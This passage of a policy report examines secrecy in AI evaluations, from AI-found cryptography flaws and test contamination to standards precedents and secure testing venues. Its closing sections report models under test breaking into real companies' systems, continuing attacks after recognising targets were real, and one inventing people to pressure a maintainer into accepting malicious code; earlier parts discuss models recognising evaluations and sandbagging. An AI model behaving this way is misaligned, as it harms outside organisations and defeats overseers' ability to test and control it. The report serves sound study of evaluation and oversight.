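Publication also let people check the results, though some were easier to check than others. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that anyone could run the code for the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. A subtle speed-up like the AES result is harder to check, because even with a computer-checked proof, human experts may have to confirm that the theorem describes the right thing. Openness helps most with results like this, where a few insiders could most easily be wrong.

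### The dispute over AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws are mathematical. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

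The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. But they announced that they were moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and encouraged everyone else to follow the NSA's advice to switch.

For most defenders, the warning is almost as useful as the full result. A bank can replace vulnerable encryption without knowing how the attack works, whereas in the botulinum case scientists needed the withheld sequence to work on a treatment. But the warning is also an idea hazard, because rival laboratories learn from it that there is something to find. The dates may have been left out to limit this hazard, since they could help a rival estimate how capable a model it would need.

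Outsiders have had to accept the finding on trust because independent cryptographers cannot test it without the method. They have some reassurance from the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid after a briefing from the NSA, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

The NSA wanted to restrict the research as well as its publication, and asked the three companies to pause it. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had complied, but Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking as Top Labs Pause Crypto Research*, relayed a Reuters report that they had. According to that report, Google's work had been nearly at a standstill since November and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The joint statement did not mention a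 pause.

The agency was also considering longer-term rules that might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and make it harder for commercial users to use AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Faisal added that the NSA wanted to see significant findings first.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, objected to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she accepted that researchers should disclose a threat to working systems carefully and allow time for fixes. But she argued that modern cryptography owes its strength to decades of open research and determined attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a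 company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

The companies cited her argument with approval while keeping their methods secret. These positions are compatible because she and they broadly agree on temporary secrecy for a result that could break working systems. The disagreement with the NSA is about whether officials should slow the research and decide who may do it. Her argument about adversaries also has a limit, because even temporary secrecy can help defenders. If a rival would need another year to find the same weakness, keeping the method secret gives defenders that year to switch.

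Anthropic handled a separate finding from the same weeks more openly. It privately shared work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption, with several outside cryptographers, then published it on 30 November. A group of cryptographers released its own assessment alongside it. Knodel (2026) reported in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the group had found no practical break in any standard in use. The proposed attack would need more computation than attacks cryptographers already knew.

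Before publication, rumours had suggested something far worse. Knodel observed that the group's promise of a statement had encouraged the speculation, because people took the existence of a review as evidence of a catastrophe. The careful handling had therefore created an attention hazard. The published assessment could correct the rumours about lattices, but the methods behind the other weaknesses are secret, so the public has only official reassurance about those.

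### Models that train on the test or recognise it

An autonomy evaluation might test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, or whether it evades monitoring when its instructions give it a reason to. Publishing such a test usually gives a human attacker little help, unless it includes a powerful set-up for cyberattacks. The greater danger is that publication ruins the test, because models may be trained on it or learn to recognise it.

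The first problem is contamination, which occurs when published tasks and solutions end up in a model's training data. If a model can solve 100 of the 200 tasks on a test by itself and has memorised the solutions to another 60, it will score 80% instead of 50%. Evaluators may then think the model is more dangerous than it is. They may also make the opposite mistake later and dismiss a real jump in ability as contamination.

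Evaluators can limit this by keeping some tasks private, writing new ones for each round, or changing the details of old ones so that a memorised solution fails. Some evaluators also put a unique string in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from their training data. That works only if developers look for the string and everyone who copies the test keeps it.

It is harder to stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested. A model can notice that a situation looks like a test without having seen the particular task. The signs might include an implausibly convenient password or a company that seems to exist only for the exercise. A model could learn these signs from descriptions of earlier tests, so evaluators need to protect their methods as well as the answers.

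Recognition affects tests of ability and tests of behaviour differently. A driving examiner can still measure a learner's ability when she knows the marking scheme, but sitting beside her is a poor way to find out whether she speeds when alone. Similarly, a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Recognition can undermine tests of ability too, since Vaccaro and colleagues warn of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide a dangerous ability.

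In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret, although the model did not necessarily change its behaviour in all of those cases.

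Secrecy seems to be only a partial remedy, since the institute keeps much of its testing private and the model still suspected a test. Making scenarios more realistic might help more than further restricting who can read about them.

### Separating information hazards from other reasons for secrecy

Publishing a test can contaminate it, and a developer might then release a dangerous model after a misleading result. Publication creates a risk in this loose sense, but the danger comes from losing a good measurement. An information hazard in the sense relevant to closed venues comes from what someone can do with the knowledge.

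Trade secrets are a third reason for confidentiality. A developer may not want competitors to learn how it trains a model or how much computing power a test used. Disclosure could cost the developer money without making anyone less safe.

| Reason for secrecy | Who should not see the material | When secrecy can end | A narrower remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | People who might use it to cause harm | When a fix is in place or the knowledge is widely available | Redaction, or access for vetted experts |
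| Contamination or recognition | Developers' training teams and the models themselves | When evaluators retire the test | Fresh, varied or more realistic tasks |
| Trade secret | Competitors | When the information loses its commercial value | A confidentiality agreement |

The reasons for keeping an evaluation closed can conflict. If a test reveals a dangerous flaw in a model's safeguards, the developer has to know about the flaw to fix it, but evaluators should keep the tasks from the developer to prevent contamination. A security clearance does not resolve this, because a cleared employee of the developer could still pass on what the test looks like. Evaluators would do better to tell the developer about the flaw and withhold the rest of the test.

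The difference also matters when a test becomes obsolete. Once evaluators have replaced a set of autonomy tasks, they can publish the old ones and outsiders can check them for mistakes, but a retired biology rubric may still be as hazardous as when it was new. If an evaluator describes both only as "sensitive", readers can't tell which material should eventually become public.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep the plans for uplift studies in an access-controlled register and have independent experts review them before each study starts. Auditors could then check that researchers had not changed their plans after seeing the results, while sensitive protocols stayed private. Not all of the register would need to be classified, since many of the plans would contain nothing useful to an attacker.

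### When a model could produce the method itself

How much a published evaluation method raises an attacker's chance of success depends on what the attacker could learn elsewhere, which now includes what they could get from an AI model. Hiding an elicitation set-up does little if a freely available model can write one on request. The same reasoning applies to the biological tools that the UK institute asked coding agents to rebuild.

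Safeguards may stop a public model from answering, but they are unreliable. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices benefited from models that had safeguards. Users can also remove the safeguards from open models.

Even so, a model's answer is less useful to an attacker than one that experts have checked. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and a model has an independent 90% chance of giving the right information for each. The chance that all ten answers are right is about 35% (0.9¹⁰), and a novice may not be able to tell which are wrong. An expert-checked answer key would raise the chance of having fully correct instructions to nearly 100%, although the attacker would still have to carry them out.

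If a later model is right 99% of the time at each step, it will produce a fully correct set about 90% of the time. The key then adds around 10 percentage points instead of 65. Secrecy therefore gives less protection as models improve, and a good reason to withhold a method in 2026 may be a weak one a year or two later. Secrecy still helps in cases where models fail, which are the cases evaluators most want to include in a hard test.

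Revealing which threats a government chose to test would create a longer-lasting attention hazard. A capable model might suggest a hundred ways to cause harm, and an attacker who knew which few the government's experts took seriously could ask the model about those.

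## Whether open standards bodies would have to publish dangerous methods

Consensus standards bodies generally have to show drafts to all their members and then publish the result. Supporters of closed evaluation argue that these bodies therefore cannot handle dangerous tests. They assume that a standard for AI testing would have to contain hazardous information, but standards writers in other dangerous fields have often avoided including any.

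### How a draft becomes an ISO standard

ISO writes its AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two share a committee, JTC 1, whose AI subcommittee is SC 42. The stages below follow ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023).

| Stage | What happens | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start the project | The committee's national members |
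| Preparation | A working group writes the first drafts | Experts whom national bodies nominate |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a draft or vote on it | All the committee's national members and their advisers |
| Enquiry | All ISO and IEC members can vote on a full draft | Every national body and, in many countries, the public |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text | Every national body |
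| Publication | ISO and IEC sell the standard | Anyone who buys it |

According to ISO, the vote on a proposal lasts three months. To pass, the proposal needs a simple majority of the committee's participating members, and at least five of them must nominate experts. The committee stage is optional, but a committee that uses it can circulate successive drafts until members agree, according to an ISO participants' guide (2020).

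A hazardous passage would be easiest to contain in the working group. At the committee stage, it would go to every national member body and its domestic expert advisers. If 30 national bodies each showed a draft to ten people, and each of the 300 readers independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance of a leak would be about 26%. By the enquiry stage, the passage could not be kept secret, because many national bodies invite public comment.

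A committee also has little control over who reads its drafts. Each national body, such as ANSI in the United States, chooses its own delegates and experts. SC 42, whose members include the American and Chinese national bodies, cannot require security clearances. ISO's *Policy on communication of committee work* (2016) covers what participants may tell outsiders, including journalists and social media readers, but breaking a committee's rules is not a crime, as leaking classified information is.

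### What AI standards contain now

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that SC 42 produces both requirements and guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and auditors can certify a company against them. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people. ISO/IEC 27090, which had reached its final draft by April 2026, covers attacks on AI systems but not how to measure a model's ability to attack others.

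The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reported that their joint committee had 25 projects under way and 15 published standards. The work covers risk management, quality management, trustworthiness and ways of checking compliance, according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

These documents contain rules and some methods, but none of the standards named here includes questions about pathogens, a computer network for a model to break into, or a task in which a model tries to copy itself. SC 42 also has a project on red-teaming, which is probably where such material would appear if a committee ever allowed it.

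This record is weaker evidence for open standards than it looks, because the committees have avoided hazardous material partly by keeping their standards general. The European Commission's research centre wanted a few requirements that would apply to many kinds of AI system. *Lost in Vagueness* found this hard to reconcile with the demand for concrete tests, and argued that robustness standards should give companies clear requirements for choosing tests, measures and thresholds. If each company chooses its own test, the standard does not have to publish one, but two companies can comply using tests of very different difficulty.

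Committees also cannot standardise methods that do not yet exist. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes mature, shared methods for AI as still emerging. A supporter of closed evaluation could therefore argue that AI standards are safe to publish only because they omit the difficult methods. Smartcard testing is a better guide to whether a public standard can govern such methods without disclosing them.

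### Public scores and restricted attacks on smartcards

The chip in a bank card or passport holds secret keys, which a well-equipped attacker may be able to extract. Laboratories test these chips under the Common Criteria, a public standard for security evaluation that ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408.

Evaluators score each attack by how much effort it takes. The scoring rules for smartcards are public, in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which European certification authorities use. An attack earns points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and number of sample cards it requires. Evaluators score the effort of devising the attack separately from the effort of repeating it.

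To illustrate the scoring with invented numbers, suppose devising a way to open a bicycle lock scores 19 points for effort and repeating it scores 8. The total is 27, so the lock passes if the pass mark is 25 and evaluators find no attack with a lower total. Customers can judge the lock's strength from the total. But a thief with the instructions would need only the 8 points of effort to repeat the attack, so the evaluators publish the score and keep the instructions secret.

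For smartcards, the attack instructions are in a companion document, *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Similar Devices*, maintained by a group of specialists, the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). Its distribution is controlled but it is unclassified, so this arrangement does not depend on security clearances.

JHAS also publishes worked examples. In *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, Schröder explained on the group's behalf that these use theoretical chip designs with publicly known defences. The examples show the general steps of an attack while protecting the chip makers' property, so the reason for the secrecy is partly commercial. The arrangement is still in use. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, applies the same kind of scoring in the EU's certification scheme.

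The system has failed at least once in a way that bears on AI. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues announced that some Infineon chips generated weak encryption keys, although the chips had passed Common Criteria evaluations. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. The researchers found the flaw by studying keys the chips produced, without access to the restricted evaluation. Outsiders could not tell from the public scoring rules alone what the evaluators had missed.

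An AI standard could copy this division. It could define how to score uplift, how to record elicitation effort and what counts as a fair human baseline, and government institutes could keep the tasks in a restricted companion. But the companion would need tighter control than the smartcard document, because a government can replace a vulnerable identity card but cannot take back a leaked answer about a weapon.

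### A public standard for screening DNA orders

ISO has also published a standard that deals directly with biological misuse. ISO 20688-2, released in March 2024, is mostly about the quality of DNA that companies make to order, but one clause covers screening for dangerous orders (ISO, 2024).

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reproduces that clause, which contains no instructions for making a pathogen. Producers should compare orders longer than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA, with a database of sequences from pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, the producer must investigate further or reject the order. Customers who order DNA from a regulated pathogen or toxin must describe in writing what they want it for, and ISO recommends keeping the records for at least eight years.

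An annex refers to official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. These lists are an attention hazard, but governments publish them because a company cannot screen for items on a list it is not allowed to read. The argument for publishing is weaker for frontier AI, where an institute could brief the few leading developers privately, though that would again leave out smaller developers.

Another reason the clause is safe to publish is that it leaves hard judgements to the companies. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* found that gaps in existing guidance and standards, including in their definitions, lead companies to screen unevenly. A proposal that ISO (2026) registered in June would give more detailed advice, including on orders that customers split into fragments. The committee has not yet agreed any text, but the proposal's scope already limits hazardous detail by excluding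 binding lists of controlled items, particular algorithms and step-by-step laboratory procedures.

A smaller group has taken on the harder question of which sequences should be flagged. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a consortium of DNA companies, developers of screening software, policymakers and scientists collected about 1.1 million sequences and ran them through four independent screening systems. The systems agreed on whether to flag or clear 80.5% of the sequences. They gave conflicting results for 4.4%, which at least one system flagged and at least one other cleared. For most of the rest, there was too little evidence to decide.

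Members then proposed rules to settle the disagreements, using a procedure borrowed from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes technical standards for the internet. Under this procedure, called "rough consensus", a proposal goes ahead once members have dealt with every serious technical objection. Over 11 months they made 23 proposals and withdrew one. The new rules cut the number of disputed sequences from controlled viruses by 44.3%, and the developers of the participating screening systems updated their software to match.

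The consortium published its procedure and overall results but licenses the test sequences only to qualified organisations, partly because of information hazards. This is the closest precedent for an AI evaluation standard, since people from competing companies reached consensus on how to judge dangerous material without publishing the test itself. But the consortium can decide who gets a licence, whereas an ISO committee has to share its drafts with all its member countries. The consortium now wants members from more countries, so it may soon have some of the same difficulty as ISO.

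### TEMPEST, a standard that governments kept secret

Governments have sometimes written the whole standard in secret. One example is TEMPEST, an American code name for work on the signals that electronic equipment gives off by accident. According to an internal history that the NSA declassified in 2007, a Bell Laboratories researcher noticed during the Second World War that an encryption machine produced spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory. Engineers then recorded the machine's signals from across a New York street, about 80 feet away, and recovered around three-quarters of the text it was encrypting.

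The United States and its NATO allies later limited how strongly their sensitive equipment could radiate, and they classified the limits. This was reasonable, because an eavesdropper who knows the limit can work out how good a receiver must be to pick up equipment that only just complies. A threshold can therefore be hazardous in itself. In AI testing, attackers who knew that safeguards had to survive 40 hours of expert attack would similarly know roughly how long to keep trying, though knowing that the pass mark on a secret biology test was 60% would not help them in this way.

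In 1985 Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company's research laboratory, published a paper in the journal *Computers & Security* on reading computer screens from a distance. He showed that an eavesdropper could reproduce the picture with an ordinary television set and some cheap extra electronics, though many people had assumed this required sophisticated equipment. The BBC broadcast a demonstration, and businesses learned of a risk that parts of the American government had known about for some forty years.

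Van Eck's paper led to open research on defences. In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University described fonts that made on-screen text harder to read from the screen's emissions. Meanwhile governments kept their limits on emissions secret, and the NSA blacked them out when it later released parts of its standard.

Nobody can say whether eavesdroppers or defenders gained more from the publication, because passive eavesdropping leaves no trace. But the numerical limits stayed secret even after the general danger became public. Secrecy about the danger itself had hurt banks and other businesses, which could not protect themselves against a threat they had never heard of. Governments could have warned them decades earlier without revealing the limits.

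### What the AI institutes have tested together

The government institutes that test AI models have their own forum, which has far fewer members than ISO and does not include China. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States set it up in November 2024 as an international network of AI safety institutes. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025.

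The network has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compares the members' roles in them, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
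| February 2025 | Whether models followed safety rules in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | Fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore and the United Kingdom |

The institutes published detailed methods for the third exercise, in which the United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of the fraud and privacy tasks and the number taken from each, defines what counted as a pass or a failure, and gives the scoring formulas. Most of the tasks came from public datasets, and the models' tools only simulated real actions, so a model that agreed to steal money could not take any.

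Two other AI models graded the results, and people checked the grades. The AI graders disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to the AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The AI graders were too lenient in most languages. Evaluators can learn from these details that the automated grades need checking, which they couldn't learn from a pass rate alone.

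For the cybersecurity part, the institutes used two public sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and InterCode. They gave the models ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. Doubling the token limit produced almost no more successes. The institutes also found faults in the test computers on between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, and warned that these faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. They published all of these details but withheld the names of the models.

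The exercises therefore show that governments can agree on methods and publish them, along with their own mistakes. They show much less about hazardous tests, because the institutes mostly used material that was already public. *Best Practice* (2026), the written guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has a similar gap. It covers automated tests and how to elicit a model's full ability, but leaves out red-teaming, agent tests, assessments by subject experts and uplift studies, where a detailed method is most likely to be hazardous.

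In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the AI Security Institute reported that network members agreed evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but it listed what evaluators should share as an open question. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, had proposed that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

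The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's industry department, ISED, recommends as much transparency as possible by default. It recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted organisations and developers, much like the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. Evaluators would withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks but explain how they built and checked them, perhaps with artificial examples. Techniques for defeating a model's safeguards could be shared securely with other members of the network.

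However, members do not always get to check the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that the leading institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise, while Kenya and Canada had no documented role in running models in any. In the third exercise, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the problems in Kiswahili but had little control over the tools that caused them.

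### What remains of the objection

An open standards body could write most of a standard for AI evaluation without publishing dangerous methods. An ISO committee could specify how to choose a human baseline, what to record about elicitation, how to report uncertainty and who must inspect the hidden tasks. It could leave the tasks, the answers and the most detailed threat models to government institutes. Smartcard evaluators have worked this way for years, and the DNA consortium does something similar with material that is arguably closer to a biological AI test. Even if a standards body has to publish its work, it can still contribute to evaluation as long as its drafts leave out the test contents.

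The slowness of standards bodies is a more serious problem. The vote on a proposal takes three months, and the votes on the full and final drafts usually take twelve and eight weeks, so voting alone takes more than seven months. The European AI standards have also been significantly delayed. The AI Security Institute warned that the 2.5-million-token limit in the network's 2025 exercise might be too low for more capable models. If a committee had written that limit into a standard, it might have been out of date before the final vote. A better standard would require evaluators to show that a higher limit makes little difference, because that rule would still work as models improved.

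Broad membership has benefits as well as risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts participation in SC 42 among its measures of a country's work on AI standards, and rivals may more readily accept a rule they helped to write. But those rivals would also hear the committee discuss which capabilities matter most. Even if nobody wrote down anything hazardous, a delegate with access to intelligence could reveal some of it by insisting that a particular kind of task needed a stricter threshold.

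A standards committee cannot keep dangerous methods secret by vetting delegates, since each country picks its own. Governments could instead tell delegates with secret knowledge to argue only from public evidence. That would protect the secret, but those delegates would sometimes have to ask for a rule without giving their real reason. ISO members have refused such requests before, as when they rejected the NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck.

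## Whether closed venues test better and keep their secrets

If standards bodies write the rules and leave the hazardous tasks to government institutes, those institutes have to test models well and keep the tasks from leaking. They also have to keep the models from getting out, a problem that became prominent in the summer of 2026 and has little to do with security clearances.

### Access to models without their safeguards

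Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate classifiers to block some of what gets past the training. If evaluators test a model with all these protections in place, they mostly learn how good the protections are. To find out what an attacker could do after defeating the protections, they need a version without them.

Scores depend on which safeguards the developer removes. In the cyber tests described below, the models ran without their classifiers but kept their safety training. Developers also have "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too, and scores from the two kinds of model are not comparable.

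Both governments and private evaluators get this access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of models without classifiers in an environment built by Irregular, a private company. In the Active Site laboratory trial, a group of mostly undergraduates had access to such models.

A clearance also does not guarantee access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Governments do have an advantage, because a developer might trust one with a model it would not give to a small company. But the protection comes from the agreement about who may use the model, on which machines and under what monitoring. Anthropic now sets requirements that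 outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### What the nuclear agency taught Anthropic

Secret knowledge about threats is a better reason to require clearances. The AI Security Institute argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to build such knowledge into their tests. The clearest public example comes from nuclear weapons.

In April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to help develop weapons. The work took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed it was the first use of a leading AI model in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

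After a year, the agency, its national laboratories and Anthropic started to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. As Anthropic described it, they worked in four steps:

1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to compile a list of signs that a conversation is about weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
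2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, and ran the classifier on them.
4. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts let the agency check the classifier without seeing users' conversations. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*.

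The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. Its only errors were the 5.2% of weapons prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of the whole test. Weapons prompts must therefore have been about 73% of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2), which is an unusual mix. In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80.

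Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a low error rate can make most flags false alarms. If 10 conversations in a million were about building weapons and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would catch nine or ten real cases along with about 1,000 false ones. Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. Another tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

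Anthropic published the procedure and the accuracy figures but not the list of signs. It said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. The agency kept the classified knowledge on which the list was based. Anthropic did not say whether the final accuracy figures came from new prompts or from prompts it had already used to adjust the classifier, and outsiders cannot repeat the test to find out.

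The project shows that, at least in this field, officials can turn secret knowledge into a classifier that people outside government can use. People with clearances had to do the red-teaming and decide what was safe to pass on, but the classifier runs on an ordinary commercial service. It is less clear how much the secret knowledge improved it, because Anthropic reported no comparison with a classifier built by nuclear experts from public sources.

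Biological evaluators could copy this arrangement. Officials who know about a threat would tell outside experts which bottlenecks to test without explaining how they know. This would fail where the advice itself revealed the secret, for example if only one known group was stuck on a particular step.

Secure laboratories, the other advantage supporters mention, depend more on physical and network controls than on clearances. CSIS recommends that Congress pay for secure cyber ranges (isolated networks for practising attacks), controlled biological facilities, and access for independent evaluators. It also argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce a classified network or an advanced laboratory, and that testers should not attempt this after the recent containment failures. Even a well-equipped closed venue would therefore have to use stand-ins for many of the most dangerous tasks.

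### The Shadow Brokers

The NSA, which seems well qualified to guard a collection of cyber tests, lost some of its hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools.

One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an attacker take over a computer over a network. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. Hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

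In June, the NotPetya attack used the same tool, among others. It began with a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world. The White House later blamed the Russian military and estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. During that time, every Windows user had a weakness that only the NSA was supposed to know about. The agency kept the tool to use against foreign targets, which is not the purpose of an AI evaluation. But evaluators who find a new flaw during a cyber test face the same choice of whether to tell the software's maker. Many of WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for two months, so earlier disclosure would have helped only those who acted on it.

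Secrets can also escape when people use them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some of the NSA's tools in March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after observing an attack that used them. AI evaluators similarly expose their questions whenever they send them to a developer's servers, however well they guard the originals.

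### One store or many

A central collection of dangerous tests is an attractive target because a thief could take them all at once. The collection would also be a greater attention hazard than any single test.

Suppose ten institutes each hold a different tenth of the material, and each has an independent 2% chance of theft in a given year. A single, better-guarded store might have a 1% chance.

| Arrangement | Chance of any theft in a year | Chance of losing everything | Average share of the material lost |
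|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten institutes, a tenth each | 18% | Almost none | 2% |
| Ten institutes, a full copy each | 18% | 18% | 18% |

A single store is much safer if one answer would be enough for an attacker, but dividing the material among institutes is better if the danger comes from seeing the whole collection. Giving everyone a full copy is the worst arrangement, and a taskforce of more than ten agencies would have that arrangement if its members shared complete tests. The 1% figure may also be too low, because a larger collection is worth more effort to a thief.

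Supporters of closed venues have a good reply to the Shadow Brokers example, since open publication would certainly have released the same tools. A store with a 1% yearly chance of theft has an 18% chance of losing its contents over 20 years, whereas publication releases them on the first day. The leak therefore does not support publishing a biological answer key.

It does support keeping less hazardous material. Evaluators can report software flaws to the people who can fix them, use harmless stand-ins where these work, and destroy hazardous answers they no longer need. They could also choose not to create some of the material, an option left out of the reply's comparison between secret storage and publication.

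### Models that got out of their tests

In the cases disclosed in 2026, the problems came from the models under test rather than from theft. In four incidents, models in tests run by Anthropic and its partner Irregular reached real companies' systems. Anthropic had told the model each time that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

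| Claude model | What it reached | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Kept attacking after recognising that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | A security company's systems, through malicious software it had published | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
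| Internal research model | An unrelated company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The most serious consequences came from Opus 4.7, which obtained credentials and several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5's software was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it went on attacking most of the time when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run.

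On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching about 141,000 of its own test runs two days later, and by the next day it had found the first three incidents. It published an account on 30 July. Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's search had missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic found it in August while preparing transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The investigation therefore helped before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to prepare for an outside reader. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

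In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, on the grounds that the models believed their targets were simulated. By September it had changed its mind. It had edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, and found that the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

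### The UK institute's July test

UK AISI's incident happened in a government venue. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that the models had the resources of a capable human attacker.

On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, they later found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, the earliest on 25 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

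In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. In another case, an agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

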